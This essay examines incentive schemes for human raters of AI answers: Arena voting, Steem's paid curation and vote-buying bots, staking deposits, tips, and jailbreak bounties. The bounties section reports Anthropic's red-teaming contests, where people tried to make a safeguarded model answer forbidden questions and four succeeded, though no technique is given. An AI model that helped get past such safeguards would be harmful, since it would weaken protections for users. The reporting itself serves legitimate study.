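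Arena's votes allow a rough check for the crudest kind of carelessness, always clicking the same label. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) analyses 135,634 votes from April to July 2025. The model labelled A won 35.8% of the time and the model labelled B 36.7%, and the rest were ties or "both bad". If the site assigned the labels at random, careful voters would favour each equally. B's small lead would appear if about 1% of those who picked a winner always clicked B and the others favoured neither label. This check doesn't rule out people who click at random or always pick the longer answer.

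Researchers who use Arena's votes still filter them. For a set of 6,858 comparisons of AI-built websites, *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept only votes from users who had spent between 60 seconds and 10 minutes trying out the sites. Unpaid voters can rush too, even though they earn nothing by it. They may also want to rig the ranking, a problem that led Arena to add the defences described in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*.

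Sites can offer rewards that are worthless to anyone who only wants money. *Quizz* (2015), a system that collected knowledge from the public through short quizzes, tried telling people whether they were right, showing them their scores and ranking them against others. The aim was to keep knowledgeable people playing and gently discourage the rest, whereas cash gives both groups a reason to stay. But such scores only work for questions that have right answers, so they suit preference data only where one answer is clearly better.

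Very small payments can make people try less hard than they would for nothing, as Gneezy and Rustichini found with students. Yupp had no unpaid group, so it is impossible to tell whether this happened there. Its users also got free access to expensive models, so some would probably have voted without the credits.

### Paid votes on Steem

Steem has a much longer record of paying people to vote, though on blog posts rather than chatbots' answers. It is a blockchain that launched in 2016 and supports a blogging site called Steemit. It continually creates new tokens and divides them among posts according to users' votes, and a vote counts for more if the voter has locked up more tokens. Until August 2019, authors received 75% of a post's reward and its voters received 25%. After that, the split was 50–50.

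The voters' share is called the curation reward, and it was meant to pay people for finding good posts early. From 2017 to 2019, a voter's part of it was proportional to

√(total votes after this one) − √(total votes before it)

If ten people with equally powerful votes supported a post on Steem, the first received 32% of the curation reward and the last received 5%. To discourage instant voting, Steem took away part of the reward from anyone who voted in a post's first half hour, a period it later shortened.

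A voter could therefore earn more by predicting which posts would become popular than by reading them. The best time to vote was just before everyone else did, which a program that followed popular authors could easily do. *A Puff of Steem* (Kiayias, Livshits and colleagues, 2019) models the system mathematically and identifies conditions under which it would rank posts by quality, but also shows that selfish voters could distort the result.

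Authors could also buy votes from automated accounts. In an invented example, a bot's vote adds 16 tokens to a post's reward, of which 12 go to the author and 4 to the voters. If the author pays the bot's owner 10 tokens for the vote, the author gains 2 and the owner gains 10 plus a share of the 4, without having to read the post. The new tokens come from a common pool, so other authors receive less.

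In *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms*, Li and Palanisamy (2019) analyzed records of 539 million actions by 1.12 million users of Steemit, a platform meant to pay people for their taste. They found that more than 16% of cryptocurrency transfers on Steemit went to voters they suspected of being bots. The figure doesn't measure the share of votes cast by bots, and some suspected bots may have been people.

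Yupp's scheme was less exposed to this problem. Its users apparently earned credits whichever answer they chose, so they had no financial reason to vote with the majority. The answers came from models, which couldn't pay for votes themselves, though the companies behind them could. Steem is more relevant to a platform that pays voters for picking the eventual winner or gives wealthier users more influence.

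### Making raters put down a deposit

Some cryptocurrency projects require raters to stake tokens first, as a deposit that they lose some or all of if the network rejects their work. In theory, this makes careless work costly even for someone who plans to leave, and a person with five accounts needs five deposits.

The deposit may have to be large. In the earlier bonus example, a rater who guessed on a batch of 100 judgments saved time worth $70. If the network catches half of such raters, the deposit must be more than $140 to make guessing unprofitable. A careful rater whose work the network wrongly rejects 5% of the time would then lose $7 per batch on average. Many good raters can't spare $140 or won't risk it, so the deposit selects for people with money as well as people confident in their work. The deposit's value also changes with the price of the token.

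Staking still requires someone to decide which judgments are bad. If other raters decide by majority, staking is a harsher form of paying for agreement, because a rater with unusual tastes can lose their deposit as well as income. There appears to be no independent study of whether deposits improve preference data, only the networks' own descriptions of how their systems should work.

### Bounties for finding failures

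A bounty pays for a particular result and nothing for the hours spent looking for it. Software companies have long paid bounties for security flaws, and AI companies now pay them for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something it should refuse.

Anthropic has published results from two such programmes. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), it offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a single technique that got a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public contest on a version of the system that refused fewer harmless requests. Four people got past all eight levels, and Anthropic paid them a total of $55,000. The more than 300 other contestants earned nothing.

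Bounties attract people who are skilled, confident or playing for fun, and who can afford to earn nothing. They also direct these people to whatever failure the rules describe. A hunter who wants $15,000 for a universal jailbreak has no reason to report that the model gives slightly bad tax advice, though the bad advice may harm far more users. Bounties therefore encourage raters to look for extreme items rather than the easy ones they tend to choose when paid a fixed price per judgment.

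Training on extreme cases has mixed results. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowd workers to write either ordinary questions about a text or questions that would fool a model. Models trained on the trick questions usually did better on other sets of trick questions, but worse on a varied collection of questions from other sources. The models were small by today's standards, and the experiment varied the workers' instructions as well as their pay. Still, it suggests that a buyer shouldn't replace ordinary data with failures that people deliberately looked for.

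Anthropic had a related problem with its 2022 preference data. It asked some raters to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and then choose the *more* harmful of two answers, so that the conversation would keep getting worse. Bai and colleagues concluded that this taught the model what to avoid but not what a really good reply to a dangerous request would look like. These raters weren't on bounties, but a bounty for bad answers would produce the same gap because it wouldn't pay raters to find good ones.

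Bounties also attract people who submit reports on the off chance of being paid. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, fixed 81 security flaws through their bounty programme, paying more than $90,000 in total, or about $1,100 per flaw. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, considered ending the payments because worthless reports, many of them written with AI, were wearing out his team of seven. The project ended the bounty in January 2026.

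Bounties can make it profitable to send in bad reports. If a report written by a chatbot has only a 1 in 200 chance of earning $1,100, it is worth $5.50 on average and takes a few minutes to produce. The maintainers must read 200 of these reports, on average, to find one flaw. Jailbreaks are easier to check because the buyer can run the prompt again. With a bounty for "the worst answer you can find" in a matter of taste, a person would have to read every entry.

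### Tips and unexpected raises

A tip comes after the work, so the worker can't be sure of getting one. Google Answers, which ran from 2002 to 2006, let users post a question with a price and add a tip if they liked the answer. Regner (2014), in *Social preferences? Google Answers!*, found that users tipped partly to return a favour, and that frequent users also tipped to build a reputation. The people answering tended to put more effort into answers for users known for tipping than for users known for not tipping.

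Tips worked there because answerers could look up a user's history before deciding how hard to try. A rater who judges a pair for a laboratory usually knows only the buyer, so only the buyer's reputation could encourage effort in this way. The person tipping also has to recognise good work. Someone who reads an answer to their own question can tell whether it helped, but a click on A gives the buyer no evidence of good work. Tips could reward written explanations, but they might favour the longest or most flattering ones. In a field experiment on Google Answers, higher prices led to longer answers but not better ones (Chen, Ho and Kim, 2010, *Knowledge Market Design*).

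A buyer can also surprise raters with extra pay before they start. Gilchrist, Luca and Malhotra (2016), in *When 3 + 1 > 4*, hired 266 people for data entry on oDesk (now Upwork). They offered some workers $3 an hour and others $4. They offered a third group $3, then raised it to $4 after they accepted. Workers offered $4 from the start did no more than those paid $3, but those who got the unexpected raise did more than either group throughout the job. The raise was about as cost-effective as hiring more people.

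The effect has been weaker on Mechanical Turk. In Ho and colleagues' study, workers did about as well when they expected an extra dollar as when it was a surprise. In *What Motivates Effort?*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) had workers press two keys alternately for ten minutes. An unconditional bonus of 40 cents, presented as a thank-you, raised the number of presses by about 5%, while paying one cent per 100 presses raised it by a third.

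Perhaps people feel that they have an employer when a job lasts several hours, but not when they do a ten-minute task for a stranger. If so, a surprise raise is more likely to work on raters who work for one buyer for months, such as Anthropic's regular team, than on the public on a voting site. Neither tips nor unexpected raises appear to have been tested on people comparing AI answers. It is also clear what more effort looks like in key-pressing and data-entry tasks, whereas a grateful rater might judge more pairs instead of reading each one more carefully.
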